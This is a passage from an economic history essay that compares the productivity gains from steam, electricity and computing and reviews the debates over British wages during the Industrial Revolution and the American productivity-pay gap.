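| From more computing equipment per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
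| From efficiency in making the equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Total from computing | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |

Computing supplied half of all productivity growth even in the period when Solow joked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Total growth looked poor because growth from everything else was so weak. After 1995, computing's contribution rose by 0.92 percentage points and total growth by 0.89, so on these figures computing accounts for the entire acceleration.

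Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh got smaller numbers, estimating that computing equipment contributed 0.32 percentage points a year to growth in 1973–90 and 0.63 in 1995–98. The difference is mostly due to their broader definition of income, which includes the services that households get from durable goods and so makes computing's share smaller. They also found that the contribution roughly doubled in the late 1990s.

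It is less clear whether computers also brought spillovers like those of electric motors. In 2001 Sichel estimated that TFP growth outside the making of computing equipment had risen from 0.51 points a year before 1995 to 1.13 afterwards, and many economists took this as a sign that firms were finally reorganising around their computers. In the following year's revised figures, the corresponding number for 1996–2001 was 0.47, lower than in the early 1990s. The two calculations define the computing industry slightly differently, but an estimate that fell so much within a year is a poor basis for claims about reorganisation.

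The surge ended in about 2004. David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013) that labour productivity grew by about 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004 and by about 1.5 per cent a year from then until 2012, much the same as before the surge. Computing's contribution fell from about 1.5 percentage points to about 0.6. Nine years of growth at twice the old rate left output per hour some 14 per cent higher than the old trend would have. The end of the surge does not mean that this gain was lost, because a permanent rise in the level of productivity raises its growth rate only temporarily.

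Bakker and colleagues note that the industries that make computing equipment provided 0.43 of the 0.79 percentage points of annual TFP growth from 1974 to 2012. That is a larger share than electricity, cars, chemicals and entertainment together provided from 1899 to 1941, mainly because other American industries improved so slowly in the later period.

### Objections to the dates

Growth accounts depend on how output is measured. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so they record a price cut when a new machine costs the same but runs twice as fast. Nobody has done this for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts compared American price figures with British ones, which lacked the adjustment, and concluded that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to computing's contribution. Without it, computing contributed about 0.5 points a year in 1974–90,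 still more than steam did in any period.

Productivity statistics probably also miss some of the gains from computers, because banks, offices and other services use them heavily and the output of services is hard to measure. That alone cannot explain the Solow paradox or the slowdown after 2004. Mismeasurement lowers measured growth only if it gets worse, so to explain both, it would have had to worsen before 1995, improve for nine years and then worsen again.

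Measured productivity can also mislead because firms adopting a new technology spend a great deal on things that accountants do not record as investment, such as training staff and redesigning jobs. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a year. One year, ten of them stop making chairs and work out how to run the firm on computers. Output falls to 900 chairs, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, even though the firm has also produced a new way of working. The next year all 100 make chairs again, and the new system lets them make 1,100. Measured productivity rises by about 22 per cent that year, although it is only 10 per cent higher than at the start.

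Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and rebound the productivity J-curve. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) they estimate that counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software would put American TFP at the end of 2017 15.9 per cent above the official level. The gap built up over decades, at a few tenths of a percentage point a year. They infer the hidden investment from firms' stock market values, which can also rise when firms gain market power. If they are right, part of the productivity lag is a measurement error, and firms' owners were already acquiring valuable assets that the statistics did not count.

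The economic historian Robert Fogel would have counted only the efficiency gain, because investors could have earned a normal return elsewhere. Counting only that gain halves steam's contribution in 1850–70, from 0.41 to 0.21, and cuts computing's in 1996–2001 from 1.79 to 0.77. Both contributions still peak in the same periods.

The length of each lag depends on the start date. Kishtainy argues that society has become better at using new technologies, and *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts 2021) finds a substantial lag only for steam and electricity. Computing did add more to growth each year than steam ever did. But it took 43 years to get from the mainframes of 1952 to the surge of 1995, slightly longer than the 37 years from Edison's power station to 1919. If we count from the version that made each technology cheap, computing was the slowest of the three.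 The lag therefore appears to shrink partly because computing is counted from the 1970s.

Counted from first use, all three technologies took about a working life or longer to raise national productivity. The table uses 1850 as the date when steam's effect became clear, which gives Crafts's figure of about 80 years. Using 1830, when railways first raised the productivity figures, would shorten the lag to about 60 years.

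| | Start | National productivity visibly higher | Lag | Lag from the cheap version | Largest contribution, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | Watt's patent, 1769 | About 1850 | About 80 years | About 10 years, from the Lancashire boiler | 0.41 in 1850–70 |
| Electricity (US) | Pearl Street, 1882 | About 1919 | About 40 years | 2 to 5 years, from the fall in utility rates | 0.98 in 1919–29 by Crafts's sum; about 0.44 with the spillovers of Bakker and colleagues |
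| Computing (US) | Mainframes, 1952 | About 1995 | About 45 years | 14 years from the IBM PC; 24 from the microprocessor | 1.79 in 1996–2001 |

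## British wages and profits in the steam age

Historians have argued since the 1840s about who received the extra output of the British Industrial Revolution. Friedrich Engels, writing in 1845, thought the factory owners had taken almost all of it. Allen (2009) examined the claim in *Engels' pause* by comparing output per worker with the average real wage. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

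Allen's yearly growth rates put the standstill in the first three decades of the nineteenth century:

| Per cent a year | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–30 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–60 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Allen estimated total wages by multiplying the average wage by the number of workers, and total farm rent by multiplying the average rent by the area of farmland. He counted the rest of GDP as profit, including house rents and whatever owners earned by running their firms well. Capital's share of national income rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to about half, and returned to its old level only around 1900. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to over 20 per cent.

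Because profit is a remainder in this calculation, any underestimate of wages becomes an overestimate of profits. Company records offer a partial check. Cotton firms earned 9 to 13 per cent around 1800, and wool firms earned 12 to 16 per cent in the 1850s. About half of the wool firms' capital was credit to customers, so Allen estimates their buildings and machines earned over 20 per cent. But these are all textile firms, and most of the economy had changed much less.

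### Allen's explanation: capital had to catch up

In a hypothetical weaving shed, 100 weavers mind one loom each. An improvement then lets each weaver mind two, so 50 weavers can run the whole shed. Looms are now scarce and weavers plentiful, so profit per loom goes up, while the weavers compete for jobs and cannot get a rise. The owner saves part of the profit and buys more looms. Once there are 200, all 100 weavers have work, each produces twice as much as before, and the owner has to compete with other employers to keep them.

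Allen's model applies this reasoning to the whole country. In the model, new technology has the same effect as adding workers. He estimates that this effect was equivalent to the workforce growing by an extra 0.4 per cent a year before 1801 and 1.3 per cent a year over the next three decades. Capital did not grow fast enough to equip so much extra labour, so the return on capital rose.

How much this shifts income towards owners depends on how easily employers can substitute between labour and capital. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which Allen puts at about 0.2 for 1810. At that value, employers raise capital per worker by only about 2 per cent when labour becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to capital. Allen gives two reasons why the figure is so low. Much investment went into housing and other building for the growing towns, and each new job needed roughly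 the same amount of it. Most trades also had only one practical way of working. In the 1760s, for example, weavers in high-wage England used much the same looms as weavers in low-wage India.

Higher profits then funded the investment that let wages catch up with productivity. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that only capitalists and landlords save, capitalists 19.6 per cent of profits and landlords 13.8 per cent of rents. In his series, capital received 25.9 per cent of national income in 1800 and land 18.3 per cent, which implies national saving of 7.6 per cent of income. By 1840 capital's share was 38.5 per cent and land's 12.5 per cent, which raises the figure to 9.3 per cent. Actual investment rose more, from about 6 per cent of GDP in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s. Allen thinks that canal and railway building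 added to the increase. By the middle of the century capital was growing as fast as effective labour, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

The task model with few machines gave a similar result, with pay falling and then recovering as owners built more machines. Allen goes further, arguing that wages could not have kept pace because income had to move to property owners before they would save enough. That conclusion depends on his assumptions about who can finance investment. His model has no foreign lenders or public borrowing, and its workers save nothing even if their pay rises.

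Allen set up the model with the income shares of 1770 and 1860 and chose rates of technical progress that reproduce GDP. The simulated wage stays flat and then climbs at about the right time, although he did not use the path of wages between those dates as an input. It also follows the broad trend up to 1913, well beyond the years he used to set up the model. This is a success for the model, provided that the wage and output series are correct.

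### Crafts's revision

In his 2020 study of slow wage growth, Crafts kept Allen's wage data but used new estimates of GDP and its prices, published by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues in 2015. He also corrected the famous comparison of a 46 per cent rise in output per worker with a 12 per cent rise in wages, which the economist Carl Frey had used in a book about automation. By Allen's own method, Crafts finds, output per worker rose by 39 per cent between 1780 and 1840. The 12 per cent figure for wages comes from the historian Charles Feinstein, and Allen's improved version of Feinstein's cost-of-living index raises it to 18 per cent. These two changes alone shrink the gap from 34 percentage points to 21.

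The larger change comes from the choice of prices used to measure pay. Between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 43.9 per cent. Pay rose by 27.1 per cent when measured in the prices of what workers buy (the consumption wage), and by 39.8 per cent in the prices of what the economy produces (the product wage). In the table below, the first four columns of figures are Crafts's, and the last applies his formula to the consumption wage.

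| | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Consumption wage (1770 = 100) | Product wage (1770 = 100) | Labour share, % (product wage) | Labour share, % (if consumption wages are used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 58.1 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0 | 55.9 |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 | 124.3 | 60.7 | 53.3 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2 | 51.3 |
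| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 65.3 | 56.1 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2 | 54.8 |

The formula starts from a labour share of 55.8 per cent in 1800, which Crafts takes from Allen. He multiplies it by the growth of the wage since 1800 and divides by the growth of output per worker. For 1840, the product wage had grown by a factor of 1.342 (139.8 ÷ 104.2) and output per worker by 1.265 (143.9 ÷ 113.8):

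55.8 × 1.342 ÷ 1.265 = 59.2 per cent

The consumption wage had grown by a factor of only 1.163, and with that figure the answer is about 51 per cent. The workers, their money pay and the country's output are the same in both sums, so the choice of price index alone moves labour's share by eight points. (For 1860 Crafts prints 60.2, although his own wage and output figures would give about 62.)

Only the product wage is right for calculating labour's share. This is the money paid in wages divided by the money value of everything produced, so wages and output must be measured in the same prices. Using consumption wages makes labour's share appear to fall whenever food becomes more expensive relative to cloth, even if employers pay the same fraction of their revenue in wages.

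On Crafts's figures, capital's share of income rose by about 14 points between 1770 and 1860, from 17.2 to 31.3 per cent. Land's share fell by about 13 points, from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent, and labour's fell by less than one point. Crafts describes this as a redistribution from old money to new. Labour's share dipped in the late eighteenth century, but he writes that if this counts as a pause, it was over before steam mattered.

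Allen had foreseen part of the objection and also calculated labour's share in the money of the time, which needs no price index. He found that it fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. The price index therefore cannot account for all of his disagreement with Crafts. Both use Feinstein's money wages, so the rest must come mostly from their estimates of national money income. Allen used older ones by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, and Crafts used the new ones.

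Other evidence favours Crafts. Several writers of the period drew up social tables, which list the size and income of each class. Crafts reports that Allen, working from these tables in 2019, put labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. A separate estimate for 1856 gives 57.8 per cent, while Allen's 2009 series has 44.4 per cent for the 1850s. Yet when Allen set up his 2009 model, he used 58 per cent as the typical value for 1860. A large fall in labour's share between 1800 and 1850 now looks unlikely.

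### Cheap cloth and dear food

The product wage rose faster than the consumption wage because Britain exported much of what its new machines made. Suppose half of a country's output is cloth and half is bread, and its workers spend nine-tenths of their pay on bread and the rest on cloth. The price of cloth then falls by half, while money wages and the price of bread stay the same. The average price of output falls by 25 per cent, so the product wage rises by a third. The cost of living falls by only 5 per cent, so the consumption wage rises by about 5 per cent.

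The price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840 (1880 = 100). Between 1800 and 1840, the prices workers paid rose by about 15 per cent relative to the prices of British output. Much of the gain from mechanised cotton therefore went to the people who bought the cotton goods, including millions abroad.

Between 1770 and 1840 British living standards, measured by the consumption wage, fell about 17 points behind output per worker. The difference between the two price indices accounts for about 13 of those points, and a smaller labour share accounts for about 4.

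Mill owners could therefore have passed on to their workers nearly all the productivity gains recorded in national accounts, and the workers would still have felt little better off. The product wage is the measure for judging whether employers kept the gains, while the consumption wage is the measure for judging when a new technology improved ordinary lives and for testing the belief that gains spread by themselves.

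### Series that show faster wage growth

Some historians think even the consumption wage in these tables is too low. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson published the best-known case for the optimists in 1983. According to an article on Econlib, they found that real wages grew slowly between 1781 and 1819 and that blue-collar workers' real pay then doubled by 1851. Later work has not supported a doubling. Allen's wage series, which Crafts uses, rises by about a third between 1820 and 1850.

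Gregory Clark has since argued that manual workers' incomes grew much faster than output per head, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, Clark (2005) used the pay of building workers and found no trend in real wages before 1800. His later figures show a rise of 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840.

Allen's reply covers both prices and output. *Pessimism Preserved* (2007) compares the two cost-of-living indices and finds that some of Clark's price data improve on Feinstein's, but that many of his other changes make the index worse. An index combining the best parts of both is much closer to Feinstein's. Allen adds that even Clark's index shows a pause, though a milder one, and that the model fits it almost as well.

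The argument about output depends on how large national income was in 1801. Clark raised the older estimate because rents on charity land suggested that people were hiding income from the new income tax. Allen objects that these were rents on new lettings, which rise faster than average rents during wartime inflation. He also points out that three estimates made at the time are equivalent to £204 million, £241 million and £243 million, on either side of the older estimate of £232 million. Clark's figures also imply that only textiles became more productive, but studies have found gains in iron, canals, shipping and farming too. Allen has the stronger case on output, but that does not show that the wage gain was smaller.

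Historians usually know a labourer's daily wage but have to guess how many days he worked, often assuming 250 a year. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf avoided this guess in *Unreal wages?* (2018) by collecting 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, to which they added the value of board and lodging. They measure income in baskets of goods, each enough to keep one adult respectably for a year. A man's yearly income bought 2.62 baskets in the 1770s and 3.79 in the 1830s, a rise of 45 per cent. Crafts puts the rise in their series from 1780 to 1840 at 35 per cent.

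Their explanation is that people were working more days, so part of the increase in yearly pay was payment for extra labour. Part of the rise in Allen's figures for output per worker also reflects the extra days, because he did not adjust them for a longer working year. Both yearly pay and output per worker can rise in this way without anyone earning more for a day's work.

The data for the crucial decades are also sparse. Only 223 of the 6,800 payments date from 1800–50, and by 1871 just 16 per cent of hired farm workers were on yearly terms. Humphries and Weisdorf calculate the length of the working year by dividing a yearly worker's income by a day labourer's wage. For the 1840s, dividing 7,289 pence by 20.65 pence gives 353 days, which is more than a six-day week allows. Either yearly workers were by then better paid than day labourers, or the series overstates yearly workers' income.

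Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series to Allen's wages, though he does not argue the point at length. He notes that higher money wages would strengthen his conclusion, because they would raise labour's share further. Labour's share was 64.5 per cent in 1840 on Clark's figures. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that it fell below 60 per cent during early industrialisation, then recovered to about 65 per cent towards the end of the Industrial Revolution. They take the low point as support for a more moderate version of Engels' pause.

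More recent work has concentrated on prices. Horrell (2023), in *Household consumption and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869*, reconstructed the budget of a labouring family of five at eight dates and updated the weights in the price index to match. Earlier indices kept the basket fixed, although families had moved from pottage, beef and beer towards wheaten bread, tea, sugar and printed cotton. Updating the weights makes little difference for the centuries before industrialisation, but the indices diverge from the later eighteenth century onwards, the period in dispute.

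A price index based on a fixed basket of goods tends to exaggerate inflation, because families switch away from goods that become expensive. With Horrell's correction for this, inflation during the French wars probably hurt workers somewhat less than the older series suggest. The correction does not settle which money wages to use when calculating real wages.

All of these series follow men's pay. Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Family standards of living over the long run, England 1280-1850*, add the work of women and children and ask whether the whole family could live respectably. A man with a wife and three children needed about 3¼ baskets, and on Humphries and Weisdorf's ten-year averages his own pay first covered that in the 1820s. Before then, in most years, the family's living standard depended on whether his wife and children could find work. Men's wage series do not show any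 earnings that women and children lost to machines.

### Why pay rose so slowly

Crafts's figures leave two things to explain. Output per worker grew slowly, and living standards grew more slowly still.

Population growth accounts for much of the downward pressure on wages. The population grew by about 0.36 per cent a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13 per cent a year over the next fifty years. Before industrialisation, the economy could absorb growth of a little under 0.5 per cent a year without wages falling. Crafts calculates that by 1820 Britain had 35 per cent more people than it would have had at that rate, enough to cut real wages by about a quarter if the pre-industrial relationship between population and wages had held. Real wages rose by 11.6 per cent, which he concludes was a good result compared with earlier centuries.

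In Allen's model, population growth also explains much of the pause in wages. When he reruns the model with a constant population, wages rise with output after 1801, because owners no longer have to equip a growing workforce. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when real wages were rising faster than output per worker. Population growth can therefore hold wages back only alongside another problem, such as a shortage of capital or slow technical progress.

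In a related theory, the economist Arthur Lewis argued that a mass of underemployed farm workers keeps factory pay at subsistence until industry has absorbed them. Allen thinks this fits Britain badly. Only 36 per cent of British workers were in agriculture in 1801, compared with 75 to 80 per cent in the poor countries Lewis had in mind, and British wages were already among the highest in the world.

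War, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until 1846, all raised food prices. Allen sets these factors aside because his model reproduces the path of wages without them. That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model has only one good, and so only one price, and cannot be used to distinguish a rise in the price of bread from a fall in labour's share. If expensive food limited what wages could buy, the effect would appear in the model as a result of scarce capital.

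Crafts's figures suggest that war prices did matter. Between 1790 and 1810, years mostly of war with France, output per worker rose by 14 per cent. The product wage, which measures pay against the prices of what the economy produced, rose by 12.5 per cent. The consumption wage, which measures pay against the cost of living, rose by only 0.3 per cent, so higher living costs cancelled almost all of the workers' gain.

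The evidence on the Corn Laws is more mixed. Between 1820 and 1840 the consumption wage rose by 14 per cent and the product wage by 25 per cent. We would expect this if import restrictions kept bread expensive, but falling cloth prices would have had the same effect. If the laws were the main cause, the gap between the two wages should have closed after Parliament repealed them, but it was as wide in 1850 as in 1840 and had narrowed only slightly by 1860. The great improvement of the 1840s came from money wages rising relative to all prices, so cheaper imported grain was at most part of the cause. Ten-year figures cannot settle the question, since a single bad harvest can move them.

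Crafts attributes workers' small gains mainly to slow productivity growth. Output per worker rose by only 15.9 per cent between 1770 and 1820, so even an equal division would have given workers little. He checks this with two estimates of total factor productivity growth, both low for an age of famous inventions. Growth accounting gives 0.38 per cent a year in 1800–30 and 0.64 in 1830–60. The second method adds up the growth of wages, profit rates and rents, each weighted by its share of income, because higher productivity makes these payments possible. It gives 0.54 and 0.83. The two methods should give equal results, so the difference is a fair measure of how rough the data are.

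Allen's data show output per worker growing 0.63 per cent a year in 1800–30, twice Crafts's estimate of 0.31. Much of the pause's apparent severity comes from the higher figure. With Crafts's estimate, the consumption wage trails output per worker by 0.16 percentage points a year instead of 0.63.

Allen's model uses a shortage of capital to explain a fall in labour's share that may not have happened. Even if the share did not fall, scarce capital may have held back wages by holding back output. Allen estimates that increases in capital per worker added only 0.13 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in 1800–30, and nearly three times as much in 1830–60, when wages began to rise.

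Profit rates should help to distinguish a shortage of capital from employers' power to hold down pay, because if capital was short, profit rates ought to fall once investment catches up. In Allen's estimates, the profit rate doubles and then stays high until the First World War. His model can accommodate this, because faster technical progress keeps the demand for capital high, but employers' power over pay would produce the same pattern. Crafts estimates profit rates of 15.3 per cent in 1800, 14.1 in 1830 and 15.9 in 1840, which show no surge for either theory to explain.

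All these series may understate workers' gains. In the social tables, the lower middle class, which includes many clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. Allen assumes that salaried and self-employed people were a constant 16 per cent of the workforce, and raises manual pay by a fixed 14 per cent to allow for them. If the share of better-paid jobs was growing, average earnings grew faster than his figures show. People who moved into those jobs gained from industrialisation even while labourers' wages did not rise.

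### How long the wage lag was

Historians on both sides agree that pay hardly rose before about 1820. In Humphries and Weisdorf's optimistic series, a year's income bought 2.89 baskets in the 1780s and 2.94 in the 1810s. Lindert and Williamson also found slow growth up to 1819, and the wages that Crafts uses rose by 6 per cent between 1780 and 1820. Every series shows that real pay was clearly higher by the 1850s, and every estimate of how national income was divided shows the landowners' share falling. Historians disagree about the size and timing of the rise in pay between 1820 and 1850.

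Clark's figures show no wage lag. On the consumption wage in Crafts's table, it took until about 1828 for pay to match the gain that output per worker had made by 1800, a lag of nearly thirty years. Pay matched the gain made by 1840 in about 1848, a lag of less than ten years. In Allen's series, pay did not rise for three decades and took about four to start growing as fast as output. The estimates therefore range from no lag to about forty years, and ten to thirty years seems the most defensible.

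Most of the delay in wage growth came before steam had much effect on national productivity. Between 1830 and 1860, when railways and better engines began to matter, the consumption wage grew by 1.01 per cent a year and output per worker by 0.92 per cent. The delay is therefore better evidence about the effects of water-powered machinery, war and a fast-growing population than about those of steam.

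Crafts, who rejects the idea that the rich took the gains, estimates that over a forty-year working life from 1790 to 1830, output per worker rose by 20 per cent and the real consumption wage by less than 5 per cent. Wage figures also leave out the effects of living in the towns, which Allen describes as cheaply built and which affected heights and death rates.

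## American wages and the labour share under electricity and computing

American industrial workers' real pay jumped around 1920, at almost the same time as factory productivity, so electricity brought nothing like the delay Britain had seen with steam. Computing did bring a similar delay. A typical American worker's real hourly pay was slightly lower in early 1998 than in early 1973, although computers had spread through offices and factories in between.

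### Pay in the electrification decades

Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) estimates that output per hour grew by 1.79 per cent a year between 1870 and 1920, 2.82 per cent between 1920 and 1970, and 1.62 per cent between 1970 and 2014. The fast middle period began with the factory surge of the 1920s, and factory workers and the rich both shared in it from the start. *Income Inequality in the United States* (2003), by Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, uses tax returns to estimate that the top 1 per cent received about 15 per cent of income in 1920 and just under 20 per cent in 1928, excluding capital gains.

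Labour's share for these decades is hard to interpret. Irving Kravis, in *Relative Income Shares in Fact and Theory* (1959), found that employees' pay rose from 55 per cent of national income in 1900–09 to about two-thirds by the 1950s. Much of the rise came from farmers and shopkeepers becoming employees. When a farmer takes a factory job, earnings that used to count as business income are replaced by earnings that count as pay, so the employees' share rises even if no employer raises wages.

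Pay gaps narrowed sharply in the 1940s. Claudia Goldin and Robert Margo named the episode in *The Great Compression* (1992). In 1940 a man at the 90th percentile of the wage distribution (better paid than nine men in ten) earned about four times as much as a man at the 10th, and by 1950 about three times. Gaps shrank between occupations, regions and levels of schooling, and also among men with the same schooling and experience. By Piketty and Saez's estimates, the share of income going to the top tenth fell from about 45 per cent to about a third within four years during the Second World War, and stayed there until the 1970s.

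The wage compression came two decades after the productivity surge, and electric motors did not suddenly spread during those four years, so electricity is unlikely to have been the direct cause. The main candidates are wartime wage controls, unions and schooling.

### Shared growth and its end

Continuous quarterly figures begin in 1948. The best-known comparison is the Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap*, from a left-leaning think tank in Washington. Its pay series covers the wages and benefits of production and non-supervisory workers, who make up about 80 per cent of private employees. It sets this against net productivity, meaning output per hour in the whole economy after subtracting the wear and tear on buildings and equipment. The institute's *The widening productivity-pay gap* takes both series to the third quarter of 2026, and they imply these growth rates:

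| Per cent a year | Net productivity | Typical pay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1948 to early 1973 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Early 1973 to late 1995 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Late 1995 to late 2004 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Late 2004 to late 2019 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The institute describes pay and productivity as growing "in lock step" until the 1970s, but its figures fit that description only roughly. Both had grown equally between 1948 and 1960, but by early 1973 productivity was 115 per cent above its 1948 level and pay was 94 per cent above. Pay had still nearly doubled in 25 years, and no later generation of American workers has had a rise close to that.

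Typical hourly pay rose by 14 per cent from early 1973 to early 2013, while net productivity rose by 59 per cent. From the end of 1979 to the third quarter of 2026, pay rose by 33 per cent and productivity by 96 per cent.

### What is left of the gap under other measurements

Most of the argument about the size of the gap concerns whose pay to count. In *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (2015), for the same institute, Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel found that between 1973 and 2014 net productivity rose by 72 per cent, average hourly compensation by about 43 per cent, and the compensation of the median worker (half earn more and half earn less) by about 9 per cent. More than half of the gap between productivity and median compensation therefore arose because better-paid workers' compensation grew faster than the median worker's.

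The choice of price index also matters, as it did in the dispute over British wages, because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what American firms produced. In *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008), Martin Feldstein adjusted average compensation for output prices and found that it grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1970 and 2006, nearly as fast as productivity, which grew by 1.9 per cent.

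Some price indices also show higher inflation than others. If true inflation since 1979 was 0.3 points a year lower than the index implies, typical pay rose by about 53 per cent rather than 33. That difference would matter to a household, but it would not narrow the gap if the same correction applied to output. The institute's claim that inequality accounts for the entire gap depends on using the same prices for pay and output.

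The gap between pay and productivity looks larger than it is when pay excludes benefits or productivity is measured by gross output. Health insurance and pensions have grown faster than wages, so leaving them out understates the growth in pay. Gross output includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which doesn't raise living standards. Computers and software go out of date quickly, so gross productivity has grown faster than net productivity. The institute counts benefits and subtracts depreciation, so neither problem affects its figures.

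Measured with output prices, the gap between average pay and productivity was small until about 2000, but average pay has since fallen behind. The gap for median pay is large whichever of these measures is used. Since 1985 typical pay has dropped by about 26 per cent relative to net productivity. Labour's share of business output is now about 15 per cent below its 1980s average, which would account for roughly half of that drop, with unequal pay among workers accounting for the rest. This estimate is rough because the labour share is a fraction of gross output and covers only businesses.

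### Whether pay still responds to productivity

Productivity growth can still raise pay when pay is falling further behind productivity. Suppose median pay is flat in years when productivity grows by 1 per cent, and grows by 0.8 per cent in years when productivity grows by 2 per cent. The gap widens every year, yet an extra point of productivity growth goes with 0.8 points of extra pay growth. Anna Stansbury and the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers tested for this in *Productivity and Pay* (2017). They found that in 1973–2016 one extra point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in median and average compensation, and 0.4 to 0.7 points for production and non-supervisory workers. They concluded that something else was holding typical pay down while productivity growth pushed it up.

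The growth rates in the table fit this quite well until 2019. After 1995, productivity growth rose by 1.4 percentage points and typical pay growth by 1.3. After 2019, productivity growth rose again but pay growth did not. Five periods are far too few to prove anything either way.

On the day the paper came out, the Economic Policy Institute replied in *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings* that small changes in how the regressions handle unemployment substantially weaken some of the results. This objection is serious because the late 1990s had both fast productivity growth and very low unemployment, and there are only a handful of such episodes from which to estimate which of them raised pay.

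The 2018 version of *Productivity and Pay* adds a test of whether new technology drove pay and productivity apart. If it did, they should diverge fastest when productivity grows fastest. Stansbury and Summers found little sign of this in labour's share or in the ratio of average to median pay. In the table, too, the difference was similar in both periods, at 0.9 points a year in the slow decades after 1973 and 1.0 in the surge. The test deserves less weight than Stansbury and Summers give it, because it would miss automation that saves little money. Such automation can squeeze pay without causing a productivity boom, as in the task model's economy with few machines.

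Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers (2021), in *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada*, found that typical pay fell well behind average productivity in both countries because pay became more unequal and the labour share fell. There was still some link between productivity growth and pay growth. The Canadian result makes it harder to blame the gap on purely American decisions, although Canada could have made similar ones.

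### Wages by percentile

Median figures don't show how wages changed above and below the middle. *The Chart that Explains Work in America* (Garcia and Glasner, 2026), published by the Economic Innovation Group, another Washington think tank, shows that real wages at the 90th percentile have pulled away from all others since the end of 1982. Wages at every percentile plotted have also risen since the mid-1990s, so "stagnation" does not describe the whole period.

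Real wages in the United States grew in bursts. From the end of 1982 to 1996, they fell at the 10th percentile, hardly grew in the middle, and rose by less than 1 per cent a year at the 90th percentile. The median grew by 2.6 per cent a year in the late-1990s boom, then by an average of only 0.36 per cent a year for almost 14 years, up to the mid-2010s. Inequality rose mainly in these two long periods of slow growth. Unemployment was above 5 per cent in 324 of the 524 months Garcia and Glasner counted, and broad wage gains came almost entirely when low unemployment had lasted at least three years.

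Computing added most to productivity between 1996 and 2001, when pay rose broadly. That doesn't fit well with a simple account in which computers widened pay gaps by making some people much more productive. But the share of adults using a computer at work rose through both the first slump and the boom, so if computers affected pay more slowly, by changing the kinds of jobs on offer, the effect would be hard to see by comparing the two periods.

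Wage growth has recently been poor again. After five unusually good years, low-paid workers' real wages fell by 0.3 per cent in 2025 (Gould and Fast, 2026, *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*). Garcia and Glasner report that real wage growth has since turned negative even though unemployment is low.

### The dispute over top incomes

Wage series cover only people with jobs and leave out profits, dividends and rent. Piketty, Saez and Gabriel Zucman's *Distributional National Accounts* (2018) includes both people without jobs and these other kinds of income by dividing all national income among individual adults. It found that average pre-tax income per adult rose by 60 per cent between 1980 and 2014, while the average for the poorer half stayed at about $16,000. The share of the top 1 per cent rose from about a tenth to about a fifth.

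Gerald Auten and David Splinter, economists at the US Treasury and at Congress's tax committee, did a similar exercise in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024) and got very different results. They put the top 1 per cent's share of pre-tax income at about 14 per cent in 2019. They find that its share after taxes and government transfers has hardly changed since the early 1960s.

Piketty, Saez and Zucman start from tax returns, as do Auten and Splinter. Tax returns cover only part of national income, and the two teams disagree mainly about who receives the rest. Their largest disagreement is over undeclared business income. Piketty and his colleagues allocate it roughly in proportion to declared business income, which places most of it at the top. Auten and Splinter rely more on tax audits, which place more of it lower down. Piketty, Saez and Zucman respond that this spreads hidden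 income too evenly, and audits probably do miss the more elaborate kinds of evasion. The teams also differ over how to count married couples, whose numbers have fallen most among the less well off, and over who benefits from public spending such as defence and schools.

I don't think anyone has settled this. Both sides agree that the pre-tax share of the top 1 per cent has risen since 1980, but their estimates of the rise differ by a factor of two or more. The pre-tax figures matter most for judging whether gains spread by themselves, because Auten and Splinter's flat after-tax share depends on transfers and progressive taxes, which are deliberate government policies.

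### The fall in labour's share

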